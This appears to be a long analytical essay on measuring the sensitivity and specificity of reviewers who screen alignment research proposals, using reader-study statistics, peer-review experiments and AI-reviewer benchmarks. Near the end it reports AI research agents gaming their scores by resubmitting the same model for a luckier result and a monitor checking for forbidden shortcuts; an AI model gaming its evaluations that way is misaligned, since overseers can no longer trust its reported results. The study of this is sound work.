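Many reader studies don't report enough for anyone to check this. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, reviewed 51 studies from 2010 to 2012, all of medical imaging. The median study had six readers. Among the gaps they found:

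- Only 6 studies said that they had trained the readers to use the confidence scale, and only 3 described how the scores were distributed.
- 21 printed no ROC curve. Of the 30 that did, 26 showed only a smoothed curve without the data points, so nobody could tell how much of it was extrapolation. Two of the other four extrapolated too far.
- 13 gave no results for individual readers.
- 5 seemed to contradict themselves between the abstract, the text and the curve.

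When the AUC did not change significantly, researchers often wrote that they had too few cases, or that the two methods were equivalent. A null result from a small study can't establish equivalence.

Both recent studies have problems like these. Goh and colleagues describe their AI's AUC as "significantly higher" than the consultants', but give a p-value of 0.21. In their methods section, they mention a yes-or-no verdict on cancer but no graded scale. Yet the junior residents' reported AUC of 0.84 is well above the 0.76 that their yes-or-no verdicts alone would give.

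Kwon and colleagues report that breast specialists' specificity fell from 75.6% to 68.2% when they used AI. Those figures are the averages for Readers 1 and 4, but the paper lists Readers 1 and 3 as the specialists, and their average fell by about two percentage points. This mistake is detectable because the paper gives every radiologist's results, as any lab running its own study should.

### How many working techniques a test set needs

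A reviewer's measured sensitivity depends only on the working techniques in the test set. If the true sensitivity is $p$ and the set contains $n$ working techniques, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the study needs $n \approx 1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 / 0.1^2 \approx 62$ techniques that work. If only 10% of techniques work, the lab would need to draw about 620 at random to get that many.

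| Working techniques in the set | Margin at a sensitivity of 0.80 | Random techniques needed at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | 200 |
| 30 | ±14 points | 300 |
| 62 | ±10 points | 620 |
| 246 | ±5 points | 2,460 |

Each reviewer would need 310 hours to read 620 proposals at half an hour each. Test sets therefore have to be *enriched*, meaning they contain a larger share of working techniques than the ordinary pool. A set of 62 working techniques and 62 duds takes 62 hours to read and gives the same margin for sensitivity, along with a margin of 10 points or less for any specificity of at least 0.80.

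Radiologists routinely enrich the test sets in their reader studies with positive cases. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) used a set of 200 mammograms that included 30 cancers, far more than screening would produce. But readers may behave differently when positives are common. Enrichment also changes the share of techniques advanced by a reviewer that work, so a lab can't take that figure from an enriched set.

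These margins are for one reviewer. Extra reviewers make the group's average more precise, but they don't help to measure A or B individually.

Even a small set can show which of two reviewers is stricter if their thresholds are very different. With 20 working techniques, A's sensitivity of 0.90 and B's of 0.50 are about three standard errors apart. Finding out which of them has better judgement is much harder, because their d′ values differ by only 0.11. If their errors were independent, the lab would need about 3,400 working techniques and as many duds to reduce the margin of error to 0.11. A lab should therefore not expect to rank reviewers of similar ability.

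### The laboratory effect

Reviewers who know that nothing depends on their answers may not behave as they do at work. Radiologists call the gap between test-set and routine performance the *laboratory effect*. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not read. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and had differed less from one another. This suggests that a test set can make reviewers look worse and more varied than they are in routine work.

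Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Screening Mammography*. Ten expert readers reread 200 of their own past cases, with the patients' earlier mammograms available in most of the comparisons. Agreement between their test verdicts and their original clinical verdicts was 0.72 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. When five other experts read one set twice under the same test conditions, their agreement was only 0.77, so verdicts differed only slightly more between the clinic and the test than between two readings of the same test. Agreement fell to 0.69 when the earlier mammograms were missing. Soh and colleagues suggest that Gur's radiologists did better in the clinic because they had computer-aided detection there but not in the test.

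They also found that sensitivity tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, although the difference was not significant. The choice of cases could explain this. Each set was supposed to include ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed. Some of those misses were probably due to chance, so a second reading would catch them whether it took place in the test or in the clinic.

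When choosing reviewers, it matters more whether people who do well on a test also do well at work. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) gave 83 radiologists test sets of about 110 mammograms and compared their scores with their clinical records. The rank correlation was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, neither significantly different from zero. The correlations were higher, at 0.46 and 0.24, on sets with 15 cancers that were hard to see, but close to zero on sets with 30 cancers.

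The low correlations are partly due to noise. For most of the test sets, the clinical sensitivities relied on an average of 26 cancers per radiologist, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points, so even a perfect test could not have matched them closely. Still, the results are a reason not to rank reviewers by a single short test. They also conflict with the advice to enrich, because the sets with fewer positives seemed to predict clinical performance better. Miglioretti and colleagues can't explain why, and with five test sets the pattern could be chance. Their result for difficulty makes more sense, since cases that everyone gets right can't separate good readers from bad ones.

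Where readers take the test may not matter much. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 test-set readings at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant overall difference in accuracy. Tests may also be more useful for catching very weak readers than for ranking competent ones. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025), in *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, found extremely low cancer detection in 2.7% of participants.

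AI reviewers may do worse in routine use for a different reason: the cases change. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) reports that AI tools may fall short of their published accuracy, especially at centres that see many women who have had breast-conserving treatment.

### A reader study for alignment reviewers

A lab could build a similar test from trials it has finished but not published, including failures. Reviewers would see each proposal as it stood before the trial, decide whether to advance it, and then score how promising it looks. The lab would compare their decisions with the trial results.

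The hardest part is keeping the proposals' results secret from the reviewers. Labs tend to publish successes, so their unpublished files will contain mostly failures. If a lab adds published successes to make up the shortage, reviewers can do well by recognising them, and an AI reviewer may have seen the papers in training. The successes and failures should come from the same unpublished source. Using the original proposals is safer than rewriting them, because someone who knows the results may describe the successes more confidently. Reviewers should say afterwards which proposals they recognised.

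Dates need checking as well. Kwon and colleagues write that they chose cases from 2015 to 2020 to avoid overlap with the period of the AI's training images, but those images date from 2010 to 2019.

The cleanest way to keep outcomes from leaking to reviewers is to collect their verdicts before each trial starts. Whenever the lab approves a trial, several reviewers each record a decision and a score, which the lab files until the result is in. This method is slow, and it covers only techniques that someone chose to test, which are probably more promising than the average proposal. It may therefore underestimate the reviewers' specificity across all proposals.

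Few labs will have 62 successes of their own. Those with fewer could pool cases with other labs, or run cheap automated trials like those in Chen and colleagues' study of AI agents, although these only cover failures that appear in a small model during a short test. A lab with 20 successes should report the 18-point margin and draw only coarse conclusions.

People will also disagree about which techniques worked. Miglioretti and colleagues faced a similar problem, because some harmless findings look suspicious enough that a good radiologist should recall the patient anyway. They scored each reader twice, once against whether the woman had cancer and once against what an expert panel would have done. A lab can likewise score reviewers against the trial result and against a panel's view of whether the proposal deserved a trial. The first score measures whether the reviewer picks techniques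 that work, and the second is fairer to a reviewer who backed a sensible idea that failed. If a trial result is disputed, the lab should calculate the error rates twice, counting the technique first as a success and then as a failure, because dropping disputed cases would make the test easier than the real job.

Alignment reviewers are also more specialised than radiologists reading one kind of scan. Someone who works on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) may be a poor judge of proposals for monitoring AI agents. If a reviewer finds 90% of working techniques in their own field and 50% elsewhere, an evenly mixed test set will give a sensitivity of 70%, which is wrong for both. Reviewers should state how well they know each topic before they read the proposals, and the lab should report results separately for each field. Each field then needs its own full sample, so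 a 10-point margin in three fields takes about 186 working techniques.

To check for a laboratory effect, the lab can add a few proposals with known outcomes to the ordinary review queue. Reviewers would agree to this in advance without knowing which proposals were tests. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which Evans and colleagues added 100 cancer cases to a clinic's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare.

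## How reviewers of AI research err in practice

No lab seems to have published a reader study that compares alignment reviewers' judgments with trial results. Most of the evidence on reviewers of AI research measures how often they agree with one another, but a few studies compare opinions of an idea with what happened when someone tried it.

### How often safety researchers agree

TASTE comes closest to the real job of screening alignment proposals. Baig and colleagues started with 93 project proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have prompted those projects and, after some filtering and additions by the team, wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the 135 proposals. Four reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their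 confidence, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

The two pairs never spoke to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the other pair's preferences. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
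|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels together | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Without the filter, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but this could be chance, because the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons and has a margin of error of at least 11 points. The researchers clearly agreed more often than chance only on the confident judgements, which made up 18% of the comparisons after discussion.

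To build the benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The team estimates that other experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. They think this estimate is slightly too low because researchers use the 1–5 scale differently. But it could also be too high, because they chose the filters partly for raising agreement in the same data. The estimate covers only clear-cut cases, and a lab's reviewers also have to judge less clear ones.

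One objection is that the researchers had too little time. They spent 90 minutes scoring each batch of 15 proposals and another 60 discussing it, or about ten minutes per proposal, for projects that might take months. Someone with an afternoon to read the related work might reach a different view, perhaps one that more colleagues would share.

The recorded discussions give this objection some support. With help from an AI model, Baig and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement:

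| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
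| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing passages and gaps in background knowledge account for about a third of the disagreements, and more time and clearer writing might resolve them. Only a trial could settle differences in what reviewers expect the facts to be, and even a trial wouldn't settle differences in how much weight they give to different considerations. Two researchers can agree that a technique would work and still disagree about whether it is worth having. In that case, neither has made an error of the kind that sensitivity and specificity measure.

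### AI models on the same proposals

Baig and colleagues then asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of the 92 pairs. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time when it used the most reasoning and 48% when it used little. The other models scored no better than chance. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences around 50% mean little.

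Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When the team hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs whose proposals answered the same question. There were only 18 such pairs, so this is about three more correct answers.

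The comparison between 60% and 77% is also a little unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague while each model judged alone. The researchers did little better than chance without discussion and without the filters for clear-cut cases.

A bigger problem for a lab is that, without trial results, nobody knows which of the 135 proposals would work, so a model that always agreed with the researchers would reproduce their mistakes as well as their insights. Reviewers in the test also pick the better of two proposals, which they can do without deciding whether either deserves a trial. TASTE therefore can't measure anyone's sensitivity or specificity.

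### From disagreement to selection errors

Disagreement between reviewers limits how accurate a selection process can be. If two equally good reviewers often rank the same proposals differently, at least one of them must often be wrong about which are best. *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) shows how to quantify this limit using only the share of proposals selected and the *inter-rater reliability*, a measure of how consistent the ratings are.

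They treat each rating as the proposal's true quality plus random error:

$$y_{ij} = \gamma_i + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that reviewer $j$ gives proposal $i$, $\gamma_i$ is the proposal's true quality and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the error. The reliability of one rating is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality:

$$\text{IRR}_1 = \frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{\sigma_\gamma^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

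Averaging $J$ ratings cancels some of the error and raises the reliability to

$$\text{IRR}_J = \frac{J\,\text{IRR}_1}{J\,\text{IRR}_1 + 1 - \text{IRR}_1}$$

If quality and error both follow bell curves, the correlation between the average rating and true quality is $\sqrt{\text{IRR}_J}$. Suppose a funder selects a share $q$ of the proposals, and call a proposal "best" if its true quality is in the top $q$. The correlation gives the probability that a proposal is both selected and among the best, and dividing that by $q$ gives the sensitivity. The specificity follows, because every undeserving proposal that gets in takes the place of a deserving one:

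$$\text{specificity} = 1 - \frac{q\,(1 - \text{sensitivity})}{1 - q}$$

Bartoš and Martinková work through the case of 2,076 grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The reliability of one rating was 0.34, each proposal had 2.79 ratings on average, and 18% were selected. The reliability of the average rating was therefore about 0.59, and its correlation with true quality about 0.77. For every 1,000 proposals, the method gives:

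| | Among the best 180 | Not among the best 180 |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected** | 109 | 71 |
| **Not selected** | 71 | 749 |

In standard terms, the sensitivity is about 60% and the specificity about 91%. Bartoš and Martinková use different terms, which are easy to misread. Their "false positive rate" of 39.7% is the share of *selected* proposals that should not have been selected (71 of 180). The usual false-positive rate is the share of undeserving proposals that get through (71 of 820), or about 9%. Their "false negative rate" of 8.7% is the share of rejected proposals that deserved selection. Someone who took that figure at face value would think the NIH lost few of its best proposals, when by this calculation it lost 40% of them. (They also write that specificity always equals one half, which contradicts their own table of outcomes.)

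These figures are optimistic because the method assumes that ratings measure the right thing and are wrong only at random. If all the reviewers share a blind spot, they can agree perfectly and still pick the wrong proposals. Bartoš and Martinková therefore treat the calculated errors as a minimum. The method also counts all disagreement as noise, which is a problem when reviewers disagree because they notice different strengths.

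Each extra rating helps only a little. By the same formula, five ratings per NIH proposal would reduce the undeserving share of selected proposals from 40% to about 32%, and ten to about 24%.

How often reviewers pick the wrong applications depends heavily on the share selected. AISI's Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications. If its reviewers were as consistent as the NIH's and it had selected on their average scores alone, only about half of the awards would have gone to the best 60 applications. The programme's staff and moderation board may have done better or worse than that, but any funder with so few places will turn away many proposals that are about as good as the ones it funds.

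Safety researchers may be less consistent than the NIH's reviewers. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, two people whose ratings have a reliability of $r$ will put a random pair of proposals in the same order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The NIH's reliability of 0.34 corresponds to agreement on 61% of pairs. The 53% agreement in TASTE before discussion corresponds to a reliability of only about 0.09, though the data are compatible with anything from zero to about 0.25. A single reviewer with a reliability of 0.09 who picked the top 18% of proposals would find about 31% of the best ones, compared with 18% by lottery. TASTE's proposals were unusually hard to separate, since an AI model had already filtered out weaker ones and the researchers compared proposals that answered the same question. Reviewers would agree more often on an ordinary set of applications,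 which would include some hopeless ones.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested the consistency of its reviewers by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Most of their agreement was on rejections, and each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

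NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the conference had rerun its review process. They also conclude that accepting fewer papers would make the decisions more arbitrary, which is consistent with the effect of a small $q$ in Bartoš and Martinková's method.

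Their method can also turn these results into approximate error rates. If two committees each accept a quarter of papers and agree on half of those, their decisions are about as reliable as a rating with an $\text{IRR}_J$ of 0.53. Each committee would then have a sensitivity of about 62% and a specificity of about 87%. The "best" papers here are those that a very large number of such committees would favour on average, so these rates exclude mistakes shared by the whole field.

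In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, compared the reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had received seven years later. They found no correlation among accepted papers. Among rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

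If reviewers can recognise the worst alignment proposals but can't tell the rest apart, a lab that set a lenient threshold would remove many duds and lose few working techniques. If it raised the threshold further, it would lose working techniques about as fast as it removed duds. The reviewers' ROC curve would be nearly flat at the lenient end and close to a straight diagonal line at the strict end.

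This evidence is limited because the accepted papers had all scored fairly well, and a correlation is harder to detect when scores vary less. Citations also depend on fashion and the authors' fame, and a technique can work without being cited. The reviewers also had finished papers with results, which people who screen proposals do not have.

### Predictions checked against results

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well human experts and language models could judge research ideas without knowing the results. The team collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that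 the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers chose correctly 64.4% of the time.

The trained system was 77% accurate on the full test of 1,585 pairs. Models without that training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. The trained system's accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which are closer to what a lab screens.

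If we treat pairwise accuracy as an AUC, 77% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 and 63.6% to about 0.5. The conversion is loose because both ideas in a pair may work, with one working better. Choosing the winner of two published methods is probably harder than telling a good method from a hopeless one, so the experts' 48.9% accuracy doesn't prove they would be useless at screening. It also can't show whether they are too lenient or too strict, because they had to choose one idea from every pair.

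*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) found a direction in reviewers' errors. In earlier work, experts had rated research ideas written by an AI model as more novel than ideas written by other experts. The new study tested whether the ideas would still be rated as highly after researchers carried them out. Forty-three researchers were each randomly assigned one idea, written by either an expert or the model. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source.

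Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. A lab that had screened these ideas by their first scores would have overrated the AI's proposals, so the errors tended to be false positives.

This is a worry for TASTE, because an AI model wrote all of its proposals. The researchers may have preferred the proposals that read best, and in the execution study, how well an AI-written idea read was a poor guide to its score after execution. But models have improved a lot since that study, and a later model's proposals may hold up better. The scores after execution were also still reviewers' opinions, based on a short paper. They show that reviewers changed their minds, but not how many ideas passed a fixed test.

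Results can also measure skill at running an approved project. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research problems. For each problem, the model designed experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, matched the best human expert's score with less than half as much computing. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, but he suspects that leaked information may have inflated its score.

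Astra leads one test of research taste but scores below chance on another. This may be because a model in TasteVal can recover from a bad idea by running another experiment, whereas a reviewer in TASTE gets no feedback before giving a verdict. TASTE also rewards agreement with ten particular people, and a model could disagree with them and be right. A lab therefore can't assume that a model that runs experiments well will also be good at choosing which proposals to test.

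### AI reviewers that look for mistakes

A lab can ask an AI reviewer to find flaws instead of giving an overall verdict. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve such systems on 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They planted 357 errors in copies of the papers. The errors ranged from small slips to blatant contradictions and were in citations, mathematics, numerical results or the general argument. Each system also reviewed a clean copy of every paper.

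In this study, a "positive" is a flagged error, so a system that catches most errors resembles a specific reviewer more than a sensitive one.

Given a one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors planted in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two smaller open models built to review papers found less than 3% in either field. One of them was trained on about 79,000 reviews written for machine-learning conferences. It may have been too small, but imitating human reviews didn't teach it to find mistakes.

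Telling an AI reviewer what to check seems to work better than telling it to be harsh. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, a long list of things to check, its detection rate rose from 28.8% to 61.0% in astrophysics and from 34.4% to 73.3% in machine learning. The share of its flags that were false fell in both fields. The strict prompt in SoundnessBench made models reject more of everything.

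Instructions were not always enough, however. Claude Code could download the papers an article cited, but it never did. Skepthical, which the team built, has to read the cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models' existing knowledge of that literature was better.

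The study reports false-positive rates below 10% for most systems, but these rates don't show how many good proposals such a reviewer would reject. They measure the share of flags on clean papers (those without planted errors) that were clearly wrong. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were clearly wrong. Most of the others pointed to real problems, because published papers have errors of their own. A lab that rejected every paper with a confirmed flaw might reject nearly all of them, including the sound ones. To calculate sensitivity, someone would have to decide which flaws are serious enough to justify rejecting a paper, then count how many sound papers pass.

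The false-positive rates also rely heavily on AI judges. Skepthical's own checking module judged the mathematical flags, and it may favour Skepthical. The team compared the judges with a human on only one paper, and only for the planted errors. The test also doesn't cover novelty, importance or whether the experiments are adequate, which are most of what a reviewer of proposals has to assess.

### Which way reviewers lean

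Reviewers seem to lean towards false positives when nothing limits how many ideas they can approve. Experts overrated AI-written ideas before anyone had tried them, and most models in SoundnessBench approved too many flawed plans unless told to be strict. Many human proposals in Chen and colleagues' study did poorly on benchmarks, which suggests that safety researchers can also be too hopeful about their own ideas.

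Funders and conferences have a limited number of places, which pushes the errors the other way, towards rejecting good work. The NIH's reviewers may have liked far more than 18% of the proposals, but the budget was too small to fund them all. A sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 91% look like the result of strict reviewing, even if every reviewer was generous. A lab that wants to know whether its reviewers are strict or generous should therefore look at the verdicts they gave before anyone applied a quota.

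Nobody seems to have measured either error rate for alignment techniques against trial results. We don't know whether experienced safety researchers reject 10% or 60% of the techniques that would work, or whether their error rates differ between interpretability proposals and proposals for monitoring AI agents.

Reviewers' sensitivity is hard to measure partly because of the time and money required. The human-written projects behind TASTE each needed at least one researcher for four months and could spend up to $15,000 a month on computing. At that rate, trying all 50 proposals in the final benchmark would take about 17 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million of computing. If one in ten worked, the lab would have only five successes on which to measure sensitivity, and an estimate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 35 percentage points.

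## How the base rate changes what a verdict is worth

Sensitivity is the chance that a reviewer advances a technique, given that it works. A lab with a favourable verdict needs to know the chance that the technique works, given that the reviewer advanced it. These can be very different. In the running example, Reviewer A advances 90% of the working techniques, but only 20% of the techniques that A advances work (90 of 450).

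### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The *positive predictive value* is the share of positives that are correct. Odds make it easier to see how this value depends on the base rate. If 10% of techniques work, the odds that a random one works are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9.

By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{advanced}) = \frac{P(\text{advanced}\mid\text{works})\,P(\text{works})}{P(\text{advanced})}$$

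and the same holds with "dud" in place of "works". Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(\text{advanced})$:

$$\frac{P(\text{works}\mid\text{advanced})}{P(\text{dud}\mid\text{advanced})} = \frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{dud})} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

The last fraction is the verdict's *likelihood ratio*, which is the rate at which the reviewer gives that verdict to working techniques divided by the rate for duds. For a rejection, the likelihood ratio is one minus the sensitivity, divided by the specificity. A verdict with a ratio of 1 carries no information about whether the technique works.

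| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of "advance" | 2.25 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio of "reject" | 0.17 | 0.53 |

At a base rate of 10%, A's approval multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 2.25, which gives 1 to 4, or 20%. B's approval multiplies them by 10, which gives 10 to 9, or 53%. The same calculation at other base rates gives:

| Base rate | Advanced by A: share that work | Advanced by B: share that work | Rejected by A: share that work | Rejected by B: share that work |
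|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 53% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 49% | 81% | 6.7% | 18.4% |

At every base rate, B's approvals are more likely to be right than A's, while the reverse is true of rejections. An approval from B is more likely to be right than wrong once the base rate passes 9%, compared with 31% for A. At a base rate of 1%, a lab that followed A would run about 45 trials for each success, compared with 11 if it followed B.

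The figures for rejected techniques are as easy to misread as the NIH's 8.7%. At a base rate of 10%, 5.5% of the techniques B rejects would have worked, but they make up half of all the working techniques in the pool.

Moving a threshold also changes how informative each verdict is. In the SoundnessBench test, Claude Opus 4.6's approvals had a likelihood ratio of only 1.35 under the standard prompt, while its rejections had a ratio of 0.10. Under the strict prompt, the ratios were 2.4 and 0.47, so its approvals were stronger evidence than before and its rejections were weaker evidence.

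A verdict also lumps together techniques that the reviewer loved and techniques that barely passed. If the two bell curves of impressions have equal width, the likelihood ratio of a particular impression $x$ is the height of one curve divided by the height of the other:

$$\text{likelihood ratio}(x) = \exp\!\left(d'x - \tfrac{1}{2}d'^2\right)$$

A technique that only just clears B's threshold has a likelihood ratio of 3.9, so at a base rate of 10% it has about a 30% chance of working. One that only just clears A's threshold has a ratio of 0.45 and about a 5% chance. A's weakest approvals are therefore less likely to work than a candidate chosen at random. A may still be right to approve them if rejecting a working technique is much worse than wasting a trial.

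### The automated researchers study

All of this requires a base rate. The best available evidence for one comes from an August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which tested ideas from both people and AI agents against a fixed standard. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier work and the scores so far, chose a method, and described it in writing before seeing any of its results. Another AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmarks or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters), and a separate program scored it.

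Each benchmark measures the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The score is the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks for that failure. In the table, a human idea "worked" if it scored above zero and passed the filter for general ability.

| Failure | Methods the agents proposed | Gap closed by the best one | Human ideas | Did any human idea work? |
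|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% | 5 | No |
| Deception | 162 | 82% | 6 | Yes |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 149 | 79% | 3 | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | 67% | 7 | Yes |
| Social bias | 169 | 60% | 4 | No |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | 0 | n/a |
| Power seeking | 125 | 41% | 1 | No |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | 0 | n/a |
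| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | 39% | 0 | n/a |
| Sycophancy (caving to the user's opinion) | 216 | 26% | 4 | Yes |

The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the untrained model in nearly all of the open-ended audits, which Chen and colleagues ran with a tool called Petri.

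Chen and colleagues have since revised the paper and retitled it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They dropped "reliably" from the title, and in the abstract they now describe general capability as "largely" preserved.

### How many of the human ideas worked

At least four of the 30 human ideas worked, one for each "yes" in the table. The ten ideas for reward hacking, social bias and power seeking all failed, so at most 20 worked. The power-seeking idea closed 23% of the gap but damaged the model's general ability too much. Chen and colleagues give no table of individual scores, so the base rate for these ideas could be anywhere from 13% to 67%.

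The true figure is probably towards the lower end. Two of the six deception ideas closed 51% and 68% of the gap, while Anthropic's summary of the study gives an average of 20% for all six. If that average includes both good ideas, the other four closed almost nothing.

Scoring above zero is also a low bar. Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on deception methods from different parts of the agents' leaderboard, and the one near the bottom, which had barely scored above zero, left the model slightly more deceptive than no training did. If a lab instead required a technique to close at least a quarter of the gap, only deception ideas could qualify, because the best human ideas for jailbreaks, sycophancy and prompt injection closed no more than 15%. Between one and six of the 30 (3% to 20%) would then count as working.

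### Why the best of 150 looks better than it is

The agents' best scores can't be treated as typical, because each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were all equally good and random error typically moved each score by 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. The best of four human ideas would be only about 5 points too high, and less here because Chen and colleagues trained each human idea three times with different random seeds.

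The agents' methods did differ in quality, so the bias is smaller than this. If true quality has a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the error has one of $\sigma$, and both follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead over the average method that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With a $\tau$ of 10 points and a $\sigma$ of 5, that is 80%. The other 20% would tend to disappear if someone reran the winner.

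Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this resubmission "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of the reruns reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but none was the method that Chen and colleagues reported.

The audits are a better guide, because nobody used them to pick the winners. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10, the middle-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the three scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The middle-ranked methods were therefore much safer than the untrained model, but the winners were little or no safer than the middle-ranked methods. Noise in the benchmark scores could explain this. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the small models may have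 had little room to improve, or that the gains continued too slowly to show up with four methods per failure.

### What the capability filter misses

The filter for general ability misses large drops partly because it rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test lies entirely below the untrained model's. At an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error on the 200 instruction-following questions is about 6 points, so the two intervals stop overlapping only when accuracy falls by about 12 points. Testing the difference in accuracy directly would detect a fall of about 8.5 points with the same number of questions, and comparing the two models question by question could probably detect smaller falls.

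All ten winners scored lower on instruction-following. Each loss was within its margin of error, but if training had no effect on this ability, all ten would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. Five winners lost 9.5 points or more on instruction-following, and a sixth, the reward-hacking winner, lost 10 on a test of school mathematics. A lab that refused to accept a measured loss of more than 9 points on any test would count these six as duds. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", but a filter this coarse cannot establish that.

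### The base rate belongs to a pool and a test

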